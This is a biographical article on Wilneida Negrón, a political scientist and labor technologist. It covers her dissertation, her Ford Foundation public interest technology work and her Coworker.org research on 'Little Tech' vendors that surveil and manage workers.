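# Wilneida Negrón: Political Scientist, Labor Technologist and Technology Policy Strategist

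## From social work to a doctorate in political science

Wilneida Negrón is an American political scientist and technologist who works on the effects of technology on workers. Her best-known research, which she did at the labor organization Coworker.org, concerns what she calls "Little Tech": the loosely regulated market of smaller vendors and products that collect data about workers at each stage of employment. She is also the author of *The Human Interface*, a book that explains workplace technology to workers. She began as a social worker and holds a doctorate in comparative politics from the City University of New York (CUNY). Her main posts are these:

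- Early 2000s (approximate): social worker and therapist
- From 2015: Chief Digital Officer, Florida Justice Technology Center
- 2015–2016: fellow at Data & Society, a research institute in New York, and an affiliate afterwards
- From about 2017: the Ford Foundation, a large American charitable foundation
- By 2023: Director of Policy and Research, Coworker.org
- By 2025: Director of Worker Innovation and Impact, Coworker.org

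Several of these dates are inferences, because employers and event hosts wrote most of the profiles and seldom dated them. The Ford date is based on Data & Society's *Wilneida Negrón*, a profile with a dated list of her writing, in which her earliest article for the foundation's blog is from January 2017. The Social Science Research Council's *Wilneida Negrón* gives her earlier Coworker title, and Interledger's *Wilneida Negrón* and Equitable Growth's *Wilneida Negrón* list her in the later role. Another version of the Data & Society profile is misleading because it puts the newer Coworker title above a 2015 biography that has Negrón "currently" working for the Florida center, which has since closed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Wilneida Negrón* lists no employer and describes her as a technology and labor policy expert.

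In Negrón's field, workplace surveillance means the collection of data about workers by their employer or its suppliers, through cameras, software, scanners, phones or wearable devices. Algorithmic management means the use of software to assign, time, rate, pay or discipline workers, with little or no human decision in each case. It often relies on data from workplace surveillance. In testimony to the US House committee on education and the workforce, Steffens described systems that combine video, screenshots, keystrokes and biometric data and send managers regular summaries. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026) says that for millions of workers, AI is already "a manager, a monitor, and sometimes a pink slip."

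### Social work and learning to code

Negrón's first clients were teenagers and families going through the court system, according to her publisher's biography for *The Human Interface*. In *A technologist approaches technology with a healthy dose of skepticism*, an undated Ford Foundation interview from her time there, she said she had been a social worker and therapist in juvenile detention facilities and in church pantries that served immigrants. She said this was about fifteen years earlier, when technology was first reaching social justice groups, which would make it the early 2000s.

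According to her publisher, Negrón saw that the tools people needed did not exist, so she taught herself to code to help build them. In *Want to build tech for good?*, a 2018 essay in the business magazine Fast Company, she traced the decision to her work in the basement of a church food pantry in Flushing, New York, where she counseled undocumented immigrant women at the age of 26. Most of them wanted food and work. Some were victims of domestic violence who needed an income before they could leave. Feeling powerless, she went to social services, other churches, nonprofits, corporate law offices, elected officials and local businesses, and found that the most useful thing she could do was connect people with one another. She came to think that technology could be another way to connect them.

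The accounts are compatible but differ on what was missing. The publisher's version describes a missing product, while the essay describes a missing connection between a person in trouble and somebody who can help, which software might make easier to find. The essay is the better guide because it is in her own words and better fits her later career, since most of the posts that followed were in research, convening and strategy. It also fits her unusually wide definition of a technologist in the Ford interview, which includes people who examine how policy gets made as well as people who apply technical skills to a social problem. Another passage of the essay, reprinted in The Brooks Review's *Building Technology for Good* (2018), adds two more early roles, immigrant rights advocate and researcher of social movements, the second of which led to her doctorate.

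### Florida and Data & Society

By March 2015 Negrón was a doctoral candidate at CUNY's Graduate Center. That year she took up two appointments, both focused on how data and software could help people with legal problems.

One was at the Florida Justice Technology Center, a new statewide nonprofit. American courts appoint lawyers for poor defendants in criminal cases but seldom in civil ones, so many people face eviction or custody disputes without one. The center was to build technology for them. The Florida Bar Foundation's *Florida Justice Technology Center launches with Florida Bar Foundation funding* (2015) reports $725,000 in start-up money and lists divorce, child custody, foreclosure, landlord-tenant disputes and veterans' benefits among the kinds of case the center would cover. The model was Illinois Legal Aid Online, then the only other statewide organization of its type. According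 to the foundation's *Florida Justice Technology Center holds its first board meeting*, the board met for the first time in September 2015 and adopted a mission of widening access to civil justice through technology, coordination and "self-sustaining programs and services".

Negrón was Chief Digital Officer of a small organization that opened in July 2015, with no physical office and plans for one employee besides its interim director, Joyce Raby. Negrón's 2015 biography at Data & Society describes the work in general terms, as developing digital products, data analysis, programs and policy to make justice systems more accessible and efficient.

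The center closed on a September 30, according to an account written for Legal Tech School by a contractor who had managed projects there and then led its development team. The account gives no year, but the writer had worked there for nearly two years and left that August, so it can hardly be earlier than 2017. The account describes technical weaknesses: the team had no standard set of technologies, which made its tools hard to maintain, and its contractors all worked remotely from different states. Funding was a more serious problem. The Florida Bar Foundation was the main funder of both the center and about half of the state's legal aid organizations, so the center had to compete for money with the groups it was supposed to equip. This is one person's view, the writer expressly declined to explain why the center shut, and the account does not concern Negrón's own work. Still, it is a good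 example of an institution limiting what its technology could achieve, and Raby's experience supports the same conclusion. She told Tashea of the ABA Journal that legal technologists had long promised that technology would be the justice system's "saving grace", and that she no longer believed it.

The other appointment was the fellowship at Data & Society. *Data & Society Call for Fellows* (2015), which New York University's ITP program circulated, describes the institute as a "think/do tank" on the social and cultural implications of data-driven technologies, with fellows drawn from research, business, activism, policy and journalism. Negrón was one of twelve fellows in its second class, which Data & Society (2015) announced in March for a September start. Another fellow in the class was Karen Levy, a sociologist and lawyer whose dissertation was about electronic monitoring in the US trucking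 industry, a subject close to the one Negrón took up years later.

The announcement called Negrón a "scholar-activist" and described her project as "data-driven civil justice triage". Triage here means sorting legal problems by urgency and the kind of help each one needs. She planned to work with civil rights groups, researchers, technologists and activists to look for ways to identify legal risks to individuals and communities, and for good practice in sharing data among the organizations that might respond.

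According to her biography from the fellowship year, she was convening national civil and criminal justice groups to examine the potential for discrimination, inequality and other civil rights problems in "big data", the very large collections of records that organizations mine for patterns and predictions. This work focused mainly on the dangers of data, whereas the plan was mainly to use data to reach people sooner. She may well have done both, and the two are hard to separate. A system that flags a family as likely to face eviction needs a good deal of information about that family, which a landlord or an agency could use for other purposes.

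In the Ford interview, Negrón gave predictive risk assessments as an example of the hazard. These tools estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. She thought they might reduce racial and gender bias in sentencing, though pretrial scores are used to decide release or bail, which comes before sentencing. But she objected that jurisdictions were using the tools without full testing and validation, so nobody knew whether they reduced bias, and she wanted independent parties to test them.

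The fellowship ended in 2016, but her connection to the institute continued. The institute's list of her writing describes her as a fellow in November 2015, when she wrote a blog post on education and technology, and as an affiliate from October 2016. One version of her Data & Society profile also lists her as an affiliate. Coworker.org's team page, *Wilneida Negrón*, describes her as a "lifelong fellow", which most likely refers to a continuing tie to the institute rather than a job there.

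The October 2016 item is a Medium post with five tips for making AI research more inclusive. It discusses the Partnership on AI, which was then new. According to the summary on Data & Society's list, Negrón considers the Partnership "a step in the right direction" but finds that it highlights a "conundrum" about what exactly people want. The criticism is mild and concerns purpose more than membership. A later Data & Society post on the same theme, *Let's Avoid an Artificial Intelligentsia*, describes the Partnership as one of the new "multi-stakeholder" organizations, which bring different interested parties into one forum.

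Negrón later worked with the organization she had criticized. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* lists her among the people involved in the guidance, which came out of a task force the Partnership convened in 2023 on involving the public in AI development. By then, the Partnership had taken up much the same concern. Its *Inclusive Research & Design* presents a program on creating AI with communities, "not just for them". There is no evidence that the 2016 post contributed to that change.

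### The dissertation

Throughout these appointments, Negrón was writing a thesis on what technology changes when people try to act together, a larger version of the problem she had met in the food pantry. CUNY dates the degree to February 2018. In *Movements and Political Parties in the 21st Century*, Negron (2018) used case studies from East Asia and Latin America to examine how information and communication technologies (ICTs), such as the internet and mobile phones, alter relations between social movements and political parties in emerging democracies. Her advisor was Stephanie Golob, who according to Baruch College's *Stephanie Golob* teaches Latin American politics and transitional justice, the study of how societies deal with past abuses after a dictatorship or conflict. Kenneth Erickson and Yan Sun were the other committee members. Negrón's publisher says she is fluent in Spanish and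 Mandarin, which are useful languages for the two regions.

Parties compete for office, while movements press their demands largely from outside, through protests and campaigns. Earlier research on the internet tended to study party campaigning and movement mobilization separately, and few scholars examined how parties and movements interacted. Negrón started from the premise that parties now face growing pressure to use ICTs to coexist with movements, complement them and even nurture them. This may be because people who can find one another and publish their demands online have less need of a party's offices, membership lists and press contacts, so a party that wants their support has to seek it out.

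In her explanation, ICTs first create new political opportunities, which is what scholars of movements call openings in a political system, such as a new ally in government, that improve a movement's chances. Those opportunities can then change the relationship between movements and parties. The size and direction of the change depend on the country's population and economy, and on its habits of resistance, activism and electoral campaigning before the technology arrived.

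That last condition is her reason for rejecting technological determinism, the view that a technology by itself fixes the course of social change. Comparing countries is a way to test this view, because if it were right, countries where people had similar access to the same phones and platforms should see similar political changes, whatever their past. Negrón concluded from her cases that "history matters", and she singled out a succession of student movements and the level of human development, a broad measure of well-being that usually covers health, schooling and income. Within human development, she stressed education.

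The point about successive student movements is the more interesting of the two because it suggests how earlier movements might influence later ones. A wave of student protest can leave behind experienced organizers, friendships and tactics, and some of its leaders may go on to join or start parties. Members of the next wave can build on these when they take up the new technology, while students in places without an earlier wave have less to build on.

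These causes are difficult to separate, though, because education, student movements and ICT use tend to rise together. A country with more schooling has more students who might protest and is likely to have more people online. A small set of case studies can trace how one led to another in a particular place, but it cannot easily show how much each contributed. Negrón's stated aim was suitably modest, to examine "potential patterns" and causal mechanisms. Technology still matters in the argument because ICTs open the new opportunities.

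Negrón's rejection of determinism was not unusual in her field. Flesher Fominaya and Gillan, in *Navigating the Technology-Media-Movements Complex*, similarly called for a historically rooted view of technological development in research on how movements use ICTs. Negrón added attention to parties and the pairing of two regions.

Before her doctorate, Negrón earned two master's degrees, one in public administration and one in international affairs, though some later profiles list the second as an M.Phil. While at Ford, she taught political science as an adjunct assistant professor at John Jay College of Criminal Justice, also part of CUNY. Her courses covered human rights and international organizations, according to the profile *Wilneida Negron*.

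## Technology work at the Ford Foundation

While finishing her doctorate, Negrón joined the Ford Foundation, which was trying to build a new profession it called public interest technology. She began as a technology fellow and later developed strategy across several of the foundation's programs.

### Public interest technology

The Ford Foundation's introductory page, *Public Interest Technology*, defines the term as "technology used to serve the public good." Its examples range from making the first online US census accessible and accurate to studying the side effects of AI in criminal justice. In a later, fuller definition, the foundation compares the field to public interest law, in which lawyers take on clients and causes that the market would leave without a lawyer. Along with engineers, it counts designers, lawyers, artists, activists and members of affected communities as technologists,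 whose job includes asking whether some technologies should exist at all.

Civic technology is narrower than public interest technology. The term usually means software and data that help people deal with government. Civic technologists normally try to make a service work better, while public interest technologists may also conclude that the service should not use the software. In Code for America's *Leading the Field*, for example, Semi Cole describes starting in civic tech at the Los Angeles mayor's office, where one task was to build automated tools that simplified applications for city jobs. Negrón did civic technology work at the Florida Justice Technology Center, and her 2015 biography at Data & Society calls her a "civic technologist".

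Companies doing "tech for good" tend to start with something they already make and look for a worthy use for it. In *A new way to think about "Tech for Good"*, the aid organization Mercy Corps praises some projects of this type, such as digital currencies for sending cash to people in need, but proposes choosing the problem first and then asking what technology it requires. Negrón later made a similar argument.

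These categories overlap (an online census could belong to the first two), and Ford's definition was so broad that it caused problems. According to the foundation's summary of a report based on 17 interviews, academics and practitioners saw the lack of shared principles, goals or even a definition as a key barrier to making the field an academic discipline. Another Ford fellow, interviewed in *There is no technology for justice there is only justice*, liked that the word "technologist" was "broad to the point of losing meaning", because it let in people with different backgrounds. Negrón was one such person, a political scientist who had been a therapist and had taught herself to code.

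### The technology fellowship

The Ford Foundation created the fellowship partly because few people with technical training went into nonprofit work. When it announced the program, it cited a report that 5 percent of computer science graduates went to nonprofits and 70 percent to the private sector. Fellows would join Ford's grantmaking teams and help them and their grantees with problems such as storing data safely, algorithmic bias and surveillance. Ford recruited three fellows a year for two-year terms, according to *Lessons from the foundation's tech fellows program*, a review by the consulting firm Reboot.

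Negrón was probably in the first group. Clift (2016) circulated the advertisement for its three positions in March 2016, and Ford had filled them by September. Her first article for the foundation's blog appeared in January 2017, before Ford had chosen its second group. The call for three more fellows, reposted in *Technology Fellows at Ford Foundation* (2017), had a deadline of March 10. The article alone does not prove that she was on Ford's staff, since Data & Society's list identifies her only as its own affiliate then. But by March 2018 she was thanking "colleagues" in another Ford post, so she most likely started in late 2016 or 2017.

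The three original posts were in equitable development; civic engagement and government; and gender, racial and ethnic justice. The last would fit Negrón's interest in bias in the courts, though none of her profiles confirms that she held it.

In her interview with the Ford Foundation, Negrón described a fellow as someone with one foot in the issues the foundation already worked on and the other in "new issues emerging out of our increasingly digital lives". She said fellows looked for overlap between the two whenever possible. Her example was student activists who wanted to know how their schools used data about them to shape individual education plans. A foundation that funds work on education might easily regard such software as a technical matter for the schools until students find that it is steering them away from what they want to study.

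She also thought that the challenges of workplace automation and mass surveillance were only beginning, and she urged advocates to accept unusual allies in responding to them. She believed advocates could slow and even end some of these trends, a more confident position than her dissertation's careful account of what technology changes.

Reboot concluded that the program had changed how Ford's staff talked about and understood technology, and that program teams especially valued the fellows' outside contacts. It described one fellow who organized a summit on emerging media and another who worked across the foundation on digital security, but did not name them, so neither project can be credited to Negrón. Reboot had also advised Ford during the program, so it was partly evaluating its own work.

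### The 2017 and 2018 lists

Negrón's article *10 tech issues that will impact social justice in 2017* appeared in January 2017, as a new administration was taking office in Washington. Three of the ten issues concern abuse of online speech: harassment and hate crimes, false news, and organized trolling, including by governments. Two concern the state's power over minorities, through databases such as gang lists and through surveillance tools such as facial recognition and license plate readers. Negrón also expected weaker regulation of cable and phone companies and less official attention to algorithmic bias, and she warned that advocacy groups would need better digital security. The last two issues, open government and the use of data and technology in organizing, are more hopeful, although she wondered whether the new administration would keep Data.gov, the federal data site.

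Nearly all the threats on this list come from governments, lightly regulated companies or hostile groups online. Employers barely appear, since Negrón mentions employment only as one of several areas, along with housing and credit, where "big data" might lead to discrimination.

The follow-up, *10 tech trends that will impact social justice in 2018* (2018), now gave the labor market a separate item. Negrón thought people should judge automation and digital platforms against existing conditions such as stagnant wages and "fissuring", the practice of splitting work among contractors and suppliers. In another item, she expected more scrutiny of government purchases of data and prediction tools from private vendors for use in welfare, policing and immigration. On biometrics, she argued that harmless-looking uses, such as the facial recognition airlines were testing at boarding, make the technology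 seem normal before anyone has settled who owns the data. Her later research on Little Tech applied much the same concerns to vendors that sell to employers.

One of the 2017 forecasts came true quickly. By the second list, Negrón was writing about the end of federal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, and about the states trying to bring it back. But most of the items describe trends already under way, so the lists are better evidence of what she wanted advocates to watch than of her skill at prediction. She credited three colleagues with suggestions for the second list that "made this list possible".

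### Bots and activism

In May 2017 Negrón examined one of these threats more closely in an article for the Ford Foundation blog about bots, applications that perform automated tasks. She reported that up to 48 million of Twitter's 320 million users, or about 15 percent, were bots. She also wrote that automated programs accounted for 62 percent of all internet traffic, but this figure is a poor measure of political activity because it includes programs that only collect and analyze information.

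Some of her examples are benign, such as bots that helped people register to vote or contact their elected officials, and bots that posted art from museum collections. In Mexico, however, "Peñabots" supported President Enrique Peña Nieto and drowned out protests against corruption and violence. Activists and journalists in Turkey, Russia and Venezuela faced similar campaigns. In the United States, automated accounts spread millions of links to articles on sites such as Breitbart News and InfoWars.

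Bots can also knock a group's website offline through a distributed denial of service (DDoS) attack, in which a network of machines sends the site so many requests that real visitors cannot get through. Negrón cited more than 400 such attacks on social justice groups in 2016, recorded by eQualit.ie, a nonprofit that defends independent media and human rights groups. The true total was probably higher, since one organization can count only the attacks it detects.

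Her main argument is about costs. Automation makes collective action cheaper for activists, but it makes disruption cheaper too, and she thought attackers had the advantage because flooding a conversation is much easier than defending one. She then put four questions to advocates:

- Do they depend heavily on social media? If so, they will find it harder to tell real supporters from automated ones.
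- Does their work make them a target? She advised them to agree in advance how to answer abusive comments, plan for a flood of traffic and report attacks to groups that track them.
- What should a bot for social justice do? One of her ideas was to have a bot release information that would endanger an activist who published it in person.
- How can automated activism coexist with older methods of organizing?

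The third suggestion is risky because a capable government may be able to trace whoever writes the bot and supplies the information. Negrón was cautious about the fourth question. She worried about "slacktivism", or half-hearted online participation, and wanted more research on whether automation increases civic engagement or makes it less meaningful. She wrote that technologists should learn what organizers need before they build another bot that asks people to act.

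### Testing pretrial risk assessments

Negrón's Ford interview probably dates from around the start of 2018, because another fellow in the same series, in *All humans are technologists*, describes Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, published that January, as a new book. Asked for an example of a technology that could do good or harm, Negrón chose pretrial risk assessments, which she said courts were using without full testing.

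Developers typically build such a tool from the records of people whom courts released in the past. They look for facts associated with missed court dates or new arrests, such as a defendant's age, earlier convictions and earlier failures to appear, and assign points to each. A new defendant's total determines their risk band, such as low or high, which the judge sees along with the rest of the case.

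A points system might reduce bias. Two judges can treat people with the same record differently, and neither has to reveal how much a defendant's race or sex influenced the decision. The system gives both judges the same score, and anyone can inspect the weights if the developer publishes them.

But the records show arrests, which are an imperfect guide to behavior. Suppose that 20 percent of released defendants in each of two neighborhoods commit a minor offense, and that police arrest half of the offenders in one neighborhood and a quarter in the other. The rearrest rates will be 10 percent and 5 percent. A tool built on those records could rate people from the first neighborhood as twice as risky even though they behave no differently. Checking its predictions against later arrests would not expose the mistake, because those arrests would reflect the same difference in policing.

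An adequate test therefore has to examine both accuracy and what happens in court, including whether judges who see the scores treat similar defendants more equally. This was the result Negrón cared about, and she presumably wanted outsiders to check it because a vendor, or a court that has already bought a tool, has reasons to find that it works.

Her demand is hard to meet because researchers can check a tool's predictions against old records before a court adopts it, but they cannot learn how judges will respond until some judges use it. A small trial would mostly solve this problem, and her complaint was about tools already in wide use. A defender of the tools could still answer that nobody has validated judges' unaided decisions either, and that delay harms defendants whom a fairer system would release.

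The fellow who mentioned Eubanks's book raised a different problem, citing her warning against studying algorithms without also studying the "core philosophies" they formalize. A test like Negrón's could show that a score narrows racial gaps in detention, but it could not settle whether courts should detain people for what they might do.

One of the interviewer's questions also described technology as "essentially neutral", wording that Ford used with other fellows too. One of them objected that "Even if tech and data systems were neutral, the world isn't." Negrón did not challenge the premise directly. She answered that people with a stake in a technology often do not learn its full risks before others put it into use.

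### Starting from people's needs

Negrón went further in her November 2018 Fast Company essay, which opens with her work in the food pantry. She argues that the technology industry's fast, top-down approach often makes social divisions worse, and that developers should understand a community's needs before they build tools for it. In the passage that The Brooks Review reprinted, she acknowledges that Mark Zuckerberg's motto "move fast and break things" gets credit for a period of great innovation. But she objects that it reinforced the ways institutions already favor some groups and reproduce bias, a view that is hard to reconcile with the idea that technology is neutral until somebody misuses it.

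The Brooks Review responded by comparing Facebook with Apple, which it said had almost the opposite ethos, and guessed that the iPhone had done less harm on balance. The comparison misses half of Negrón's argument, because a company can develop a product slowly and carefully and still decide for itself what people need. She proposed that developers should find out what people need, as she had done in Flushing. Her proposal leaves open what a developer should do when community members want different things, or when the answer is not software.

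### Strategy and the wider fellowships

In her later job at Ford, Negrón led the development of strategy across programs. According to her Social Science Research Council profile, this work connected the foundation's efforts on gender, racial and ethnic justice, technology and society, mission investing, the future of work and civic engagement. Mission investing means investing a foundation's money for social benefit as well as a financial return, and Negrón later worked with investors herself. Much of the job involved helping labor movements form economic partnerships and alliances with other movements. The job suited her earlier writing, which treated race, surveillance and work as connected problems, and it brought her closer to the labor field she joined next.

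She also co-chaired the steering committee for a group of international technologist fellowships that Ford ran with Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, and the Media Democracy Fund, a grantmaker. These programs placed technologists in other organizations, while Ford's own fellows worked inside the foundation. According to Media Democracy Fund's *Public Interest Technology Fellowships*, each host group in the Technology Exchange created a full-time job lasting at least 12 months and received a matching grant toward it. The funders hoped some of the jobs would become permanent.

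The committee aimed to increase the "impact and sustainability" of public interest technology projects. Sustainability is a concern because a fellow may leave after a year and take their knowledge of a tool with them. The committee may be connected to the network that former fellows of the three funders formed in October 2019. In its *2023 Reflections* (2023), the network describes how the pandemic disrupted its plan for annual meetings and how it set up a fund for members' projects.

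Negrón helped guide these fellowships but did not found them. Inside Philanthropy's *A Force for Good* reports that Ford granted Mozilla $3.39 million for the Open Web Fellows in 2015. She had probably not yet joined Ford. Ford Foundation's *Michael Brennan* names Brennan, a program officer, as one of the people who developed and managed the in-house program. The more than $100 million that Ford says it has committed to public interest technology since 2016 also measures the foundation's effort rather than hers.

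Negrón was also an Atlantic Fellow for Racial Equity, in a program for people working against racism in the United States and South Africa. Her profile for the program, *Wilneida Negron*, lists her as working at Ford and holding a doctorate, so it dates from 2018 or later. Her departure date is less certain. A two-year fellowship that began in late 2016 would have ended around the time of the Fast Company essay, and the strategy role probably followed. Her Social Science Research Council profile, which mentions her work as an evaluator for a 2022 fellowship, lists Ford as her previous employer and places her at Coworker.org.

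## Research at Coworker.org on "Little Tech"

Coworker.org, the organization Negrón joined after Ford, is a small nonprofit that helps people organize to improve their jobs. It hosts workers' petitions, coaches people running campaigns and researches working conditions. Its staff page, *Our Team*, names three people and still gives her older title, Director of Policy and Research, instead of Director of Worker Innovation and Impact. *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you*, an Associated Press story from August 2026, also called her "director of research and policy" (Bussewitz, 2026). Either the staff page and the press are out of date or Negrón has used both titles.

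### The 2021 report

Negrón's research on Little Tech grew out of what workers told Coworker during the pandemic about scanners that took their temperature at work, apps that advanced them part of their next paycheck, and facial recognition checks for unemployment benefits. Coworker had also just studied Shipt, Target's grocery delivery service, with Shipt workers, and found that a new pay algorithm had cut wages for 40 percent of workers. As Negrón explains in *Little Tech Is Coming for Workers* (2021), the organization began to catalog the products, and Ayden Férdeline, a technology policy researcher, built the database.

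Between November 2020 and May 2021 they recorded more than 550 products. Thirty-one percent had appeared in 2020 or 2021, and the rest in 2018 or 2019. Where they could, they noted which workers each product targeted, who had invested in it, what its privacy terms allowed and what patents its maker had filed. They took this from an investment database, the permissions that apps request in Google's app store, and the vendors' own policies.

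Products marketed as making workplaces safer made up 40 percent of the catalog, and products for hiring, retraining or otherwise "optimizing" the labor market made up 38 percent. The rest monitored performance or provided benefits and health services. The COVID-19 pandemic explains some of this mix, since few employers would have bought fever checks or social distancing sensors before it.

The most solid findings concern what vendors published about themselves. Only 35 percent of the products came with any information on privacy and data sharing. Many vendors reserved the right to treat workers' data as an asset in a merger or bankruptcy, so a buyer with other plans for the data could acquire it. Most said they would give data to law enforcement, and only a few mentioned conditions such as a warrant. About three-quarters of the products were platforms, usually sold by subscription, that let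 employers keep adding features.

Negrón also found products that could make it harder for workers to organize. One company, Perceptyx, surveys employees about their satisfaction and compares their answers with 12 million responses from other clients' staff to calculate a "union vulnerability index", an estimate of how likely workers at a company are to try to unionize. An employer with a high score could fix the causes of the discontent, or start a campaign against unionizing before workers have held a meeting.

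A vendor's description of a product is a poor guide to how employers use it. Negrón borrows the medical term "off-label" for uses other than the stated one. For example, a company might buy location trackers to enforce social distancing and then use them to time people's breaks. Workers are well placed to notice such uses, so she wanted them to document them and report them to regulators. She argued that recognizing more harms, including wage theft and injury as well as loss of privacy, would help workers file complaints, because the National Labor Relations Board and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cannot investigate without a complaint. This is true of the labor board, but OSHA also inspects workplaces on its own initiative.

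She also wanted laws that reach small vendors early, more money for the agencies that enforce labor and discrimination law, and the use of "market design", a branch of economics that looks for better rules for a market. One such rule would require companies to disclose social and environmental risks, so that pension funds and other large investors know what they are financing. Above all, she wanted workers to have more power over the technology, and she pointed to unions such as Unite Here, which had bargained for data protections.

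### What counts as Little Tech

Negrón divides the companies in this market into four types:

- Established commercial vendors, such as Oracle and Thomson Reuters, that were expanding into workplace monitoring
- Business intelligence vendors, some of whose tools monitor workers
- Military and defense technology companies, some of which sold thermal cameras and facial recognition to employers during the pandemic
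- Start-ups, app developers and newer brokers of employment data

Negrón's category of "Little Tech" includes products from Oracle, Microsoft, IBM and Facebook. She explains in a footnote that a company can be large while its individual products still count, and one of her headings reads "Little Tech isn't little." One of Oracle's products monitors cashiers' transactions and gives managers a ranked list of those it rates most suspicious.

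Negrón's reasons for leaving out Uber, Airbnb and the data analysis company Palantir are less convincing. One is that she counted products rather than companies, but that is why Oracle is included. Another is that Airbnb and Palantir have considerable market power, but so does Oracle. A better rule would define Little Tech as tools that one company sells for use on another company's workers. That would include Oracle but not Uber, which mainly uses its software to manage its own drivers. But it would probably also include Palantir, and it would exclude GoPuff, a delivery company that had raised $3.4 billion and that Negrón presents as a case study of the Little Tech market. Like Uber, GoPuff manages its own couriers. Its vendors, such as the camera company Solink, would easily qualify.

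Negrón also calls the market "unregulated", but "loosely regulated" is more accurate, because American discrimination, labor and consumer protection laws already apply to many uses of these products. She also describes a case in which outside pressure worked. HireVue, which sells software for video job interviews, stopped analyzing applicants' faces after an independent audit and a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission.

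### Argyle and the 2019 bill

Negrón's main legal argument is that laws written for the largest technology companies do not cover small ones that hold a great deal of data. Her example is Argyle, a company founded in 2018 that gives lenders and insurers access to employment records so they can verify income. Argyle said it had the records of 80 percent of American gig workers, more than 40 million people. Negrón cites an estimate that its annual revenue was below $30 million.

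A law that covered only companies with more than $50 million in revenue or data on more than 100 million people would not apply to Argyle, even though a mistake in its records could lead a lender to deny a driver a loan. Revenue is an especially poor measure of potential harm, because storing records is cheap and a young company may collect millions of them before it earns much. If regulators wait until the company passes the limit, lenders may already depend on it. Negrón calls this the "wait to get big" approach.

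The reasoning is sound, but it does not fit the bill Negrón applies it to, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019. The bill would have made companies assess their high-risk systems for problems such as bias and threats to privacy. She gives the revenue limit correctly, but the limit for personal data was one million people or devices, not 100 million. Argyle had about forty times that limit. The bill also covered data brokers of any size, which it defined as businesses that collect information about people who are not their customers or employees to sell it or give others access to it. Argyle would probably have met that definition.

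The Center for Data Innovation, a group generally skeptical of technology regulation, had made a similar criticism. In *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act*, New (2019) objected that the bill targeted only large firms, although small ones could do equal harm. This objection also overlooks data brokers, which the bill covered regardless of size. The actual gap was narrower, exempting only vendors with modest revenue, data on fewer than a million people and no business in selling that data. A new maker of hiring software might be exempt for a year or two. The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (U.S. Congress, 2019) never took effect, because it went to the Senate commerce committee that April and advanced no further.

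### The White House and the unions

In May 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for comments on the automated surveillance and management of workers. Negrón's *Response to the White House OSTP's Request for Information* (2023), which she signed for Coworker, names about twenty vendors. Prodoscore, for instance, maps who communicates with whom in a company, which could reveal who is organizing a union. Teleperformance had a webcam system that recognized remote workers' faces and checked at random whether they were at their desks. Negrón also warned that generative AI might help employers split jobs into tasks and price each one without telling the worker, which could make wages less stable.

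She wrote that she did not know what data several vendors collected or how their scores worked. Research from the outside could not settle this, so her first request was for the White House to bring vendors together with labor agencies and find out. She also asked for research on how risk scores affect groups protected by discrimination law, and for algorithmic impact assessments, with outside evaluation, to become standard in the industry. The 2019 bill would have required such assessments from the companies it covered. These requests are milder than the remedies in her 2021 report, probably because the office she was writing to advises the president and cannot make rules for companies.

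She made a more political argument with Aiha Nguyen of Data & Society, where Negrón had once been a fellow. Their article, *The Long Shadow of Workplace Surveillance*, appeared in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in a series sponsored by the Ford Foundation, Negrón's former employer. It opens with Rina, who inspects 1,800 items an hour in an Amazon warehouse. Rina carefully chooses where to leave her lunch, because a long walk to the break room would use up part of her 30-minute lunch break.

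The article draws on Negrón's report and on *The Constant Boss*, which Data & Society published, also in 2021. Negrón and Nguyen say that their organizations released the two reports independently, although Negrón thanks Nguyen for helping to develop and review the ideas in hers.

They argue that there are too many small vendors for self-regulation to work. Antitrust law is not a good fit either, because it deals with companies that dominate a market, and this market has thousands of small vendors. They prefer to use existing civil rights and disability law, since the most intrusive monitoring tends to fall on workers those laws protect. They also want to rely on unions such as the Teamsters, which had fought to stop employers from firing delivery drivers solely on the basis of digital monitoring.

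The article shows that surveillance makes it harder to rely on unions, the remedy Negrón and Nguyen trust most, particularly where workers have no union yet. Workers organize by talking to one another and discovering shared complaints, and monitoring lets managers listen. Amazon managers, for instance, had infiltrated an email list where employees were discussing a union. Negrón and Nguyen propose an alliance between low-wage workers and office staff, who are now monitored too and usually have more bargaining power. It is unclear whether office staff would use that power on behalf of low-wage workers, for example to slow down a conveyor belt.

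### Little Tech in six countries

The 2021 catalog omitted products from outside the United States. In *Little Tech Goes Global*, Negrón and colleagues (2025) examined Brazil, Colombia, India, Kenya, Mexico and Nigeria, with Férdeline again among the nine contributors. The research covered more than 150 start-ups and regional companies, according to Katsha (2025) in *Worker Surveillance Tech Is Surging In Global South, Thanks To VC Money*. The earlier figure of 550 counted products rather than firms, so the two figures are not comparable and do not measure growth.

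Several of the national findings go beyond anything in the American report. In Mexico and Colombia, some companies visit workers' homes and collect data on their families. Sanitation workers wearing "wellness" devices were fined for resting. Workers, including sanitation workers in India and ride-hail drivers in Nigeria, have resisted by protesting, forming new unions and demanding to know how the algorithms work.

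Férdeline told reporters that vendors often try their tools first in Latin America, where labor law is looser. The report presents this as part of a wider pattern in which start-ups with Silicon Valley funding take surveillance to places with weak protections. Domestic vendors also contribute to the problem and would presumably remain if the foreign investors left.

The more useful finding is that authorities in Brazil, India, Kenya, Mexico and Nigeria enforce their privacy laws weakly or unevenly. Some vendors copy their privacy notices from elsewhere and keep workers' data indefinitely. Weak enforcement complicates Negrón's earlier emphasis on writing laws that cover small companies, because even a law with no size limit would change little in a country where nobody checks whether vendors obey it.

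### Andreessen Horowitz's Little Tech

By then the term had acquired a second, much more flattering meaning. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), call it "our term for tech startups, as contrasted to Big Tech incumbents" in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024). Katsha credits the firm with popularizing the term, but Negrón was using it nearly three years earlier. There is no evidence that the firm took it from her.

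Both meanings of "Little Tech" cover a start-up that sells keystroke-logging software. Only Negrón's includes Oracle's cashier rankings, and only the firm's includes a start-up that builds nuclear reactors.

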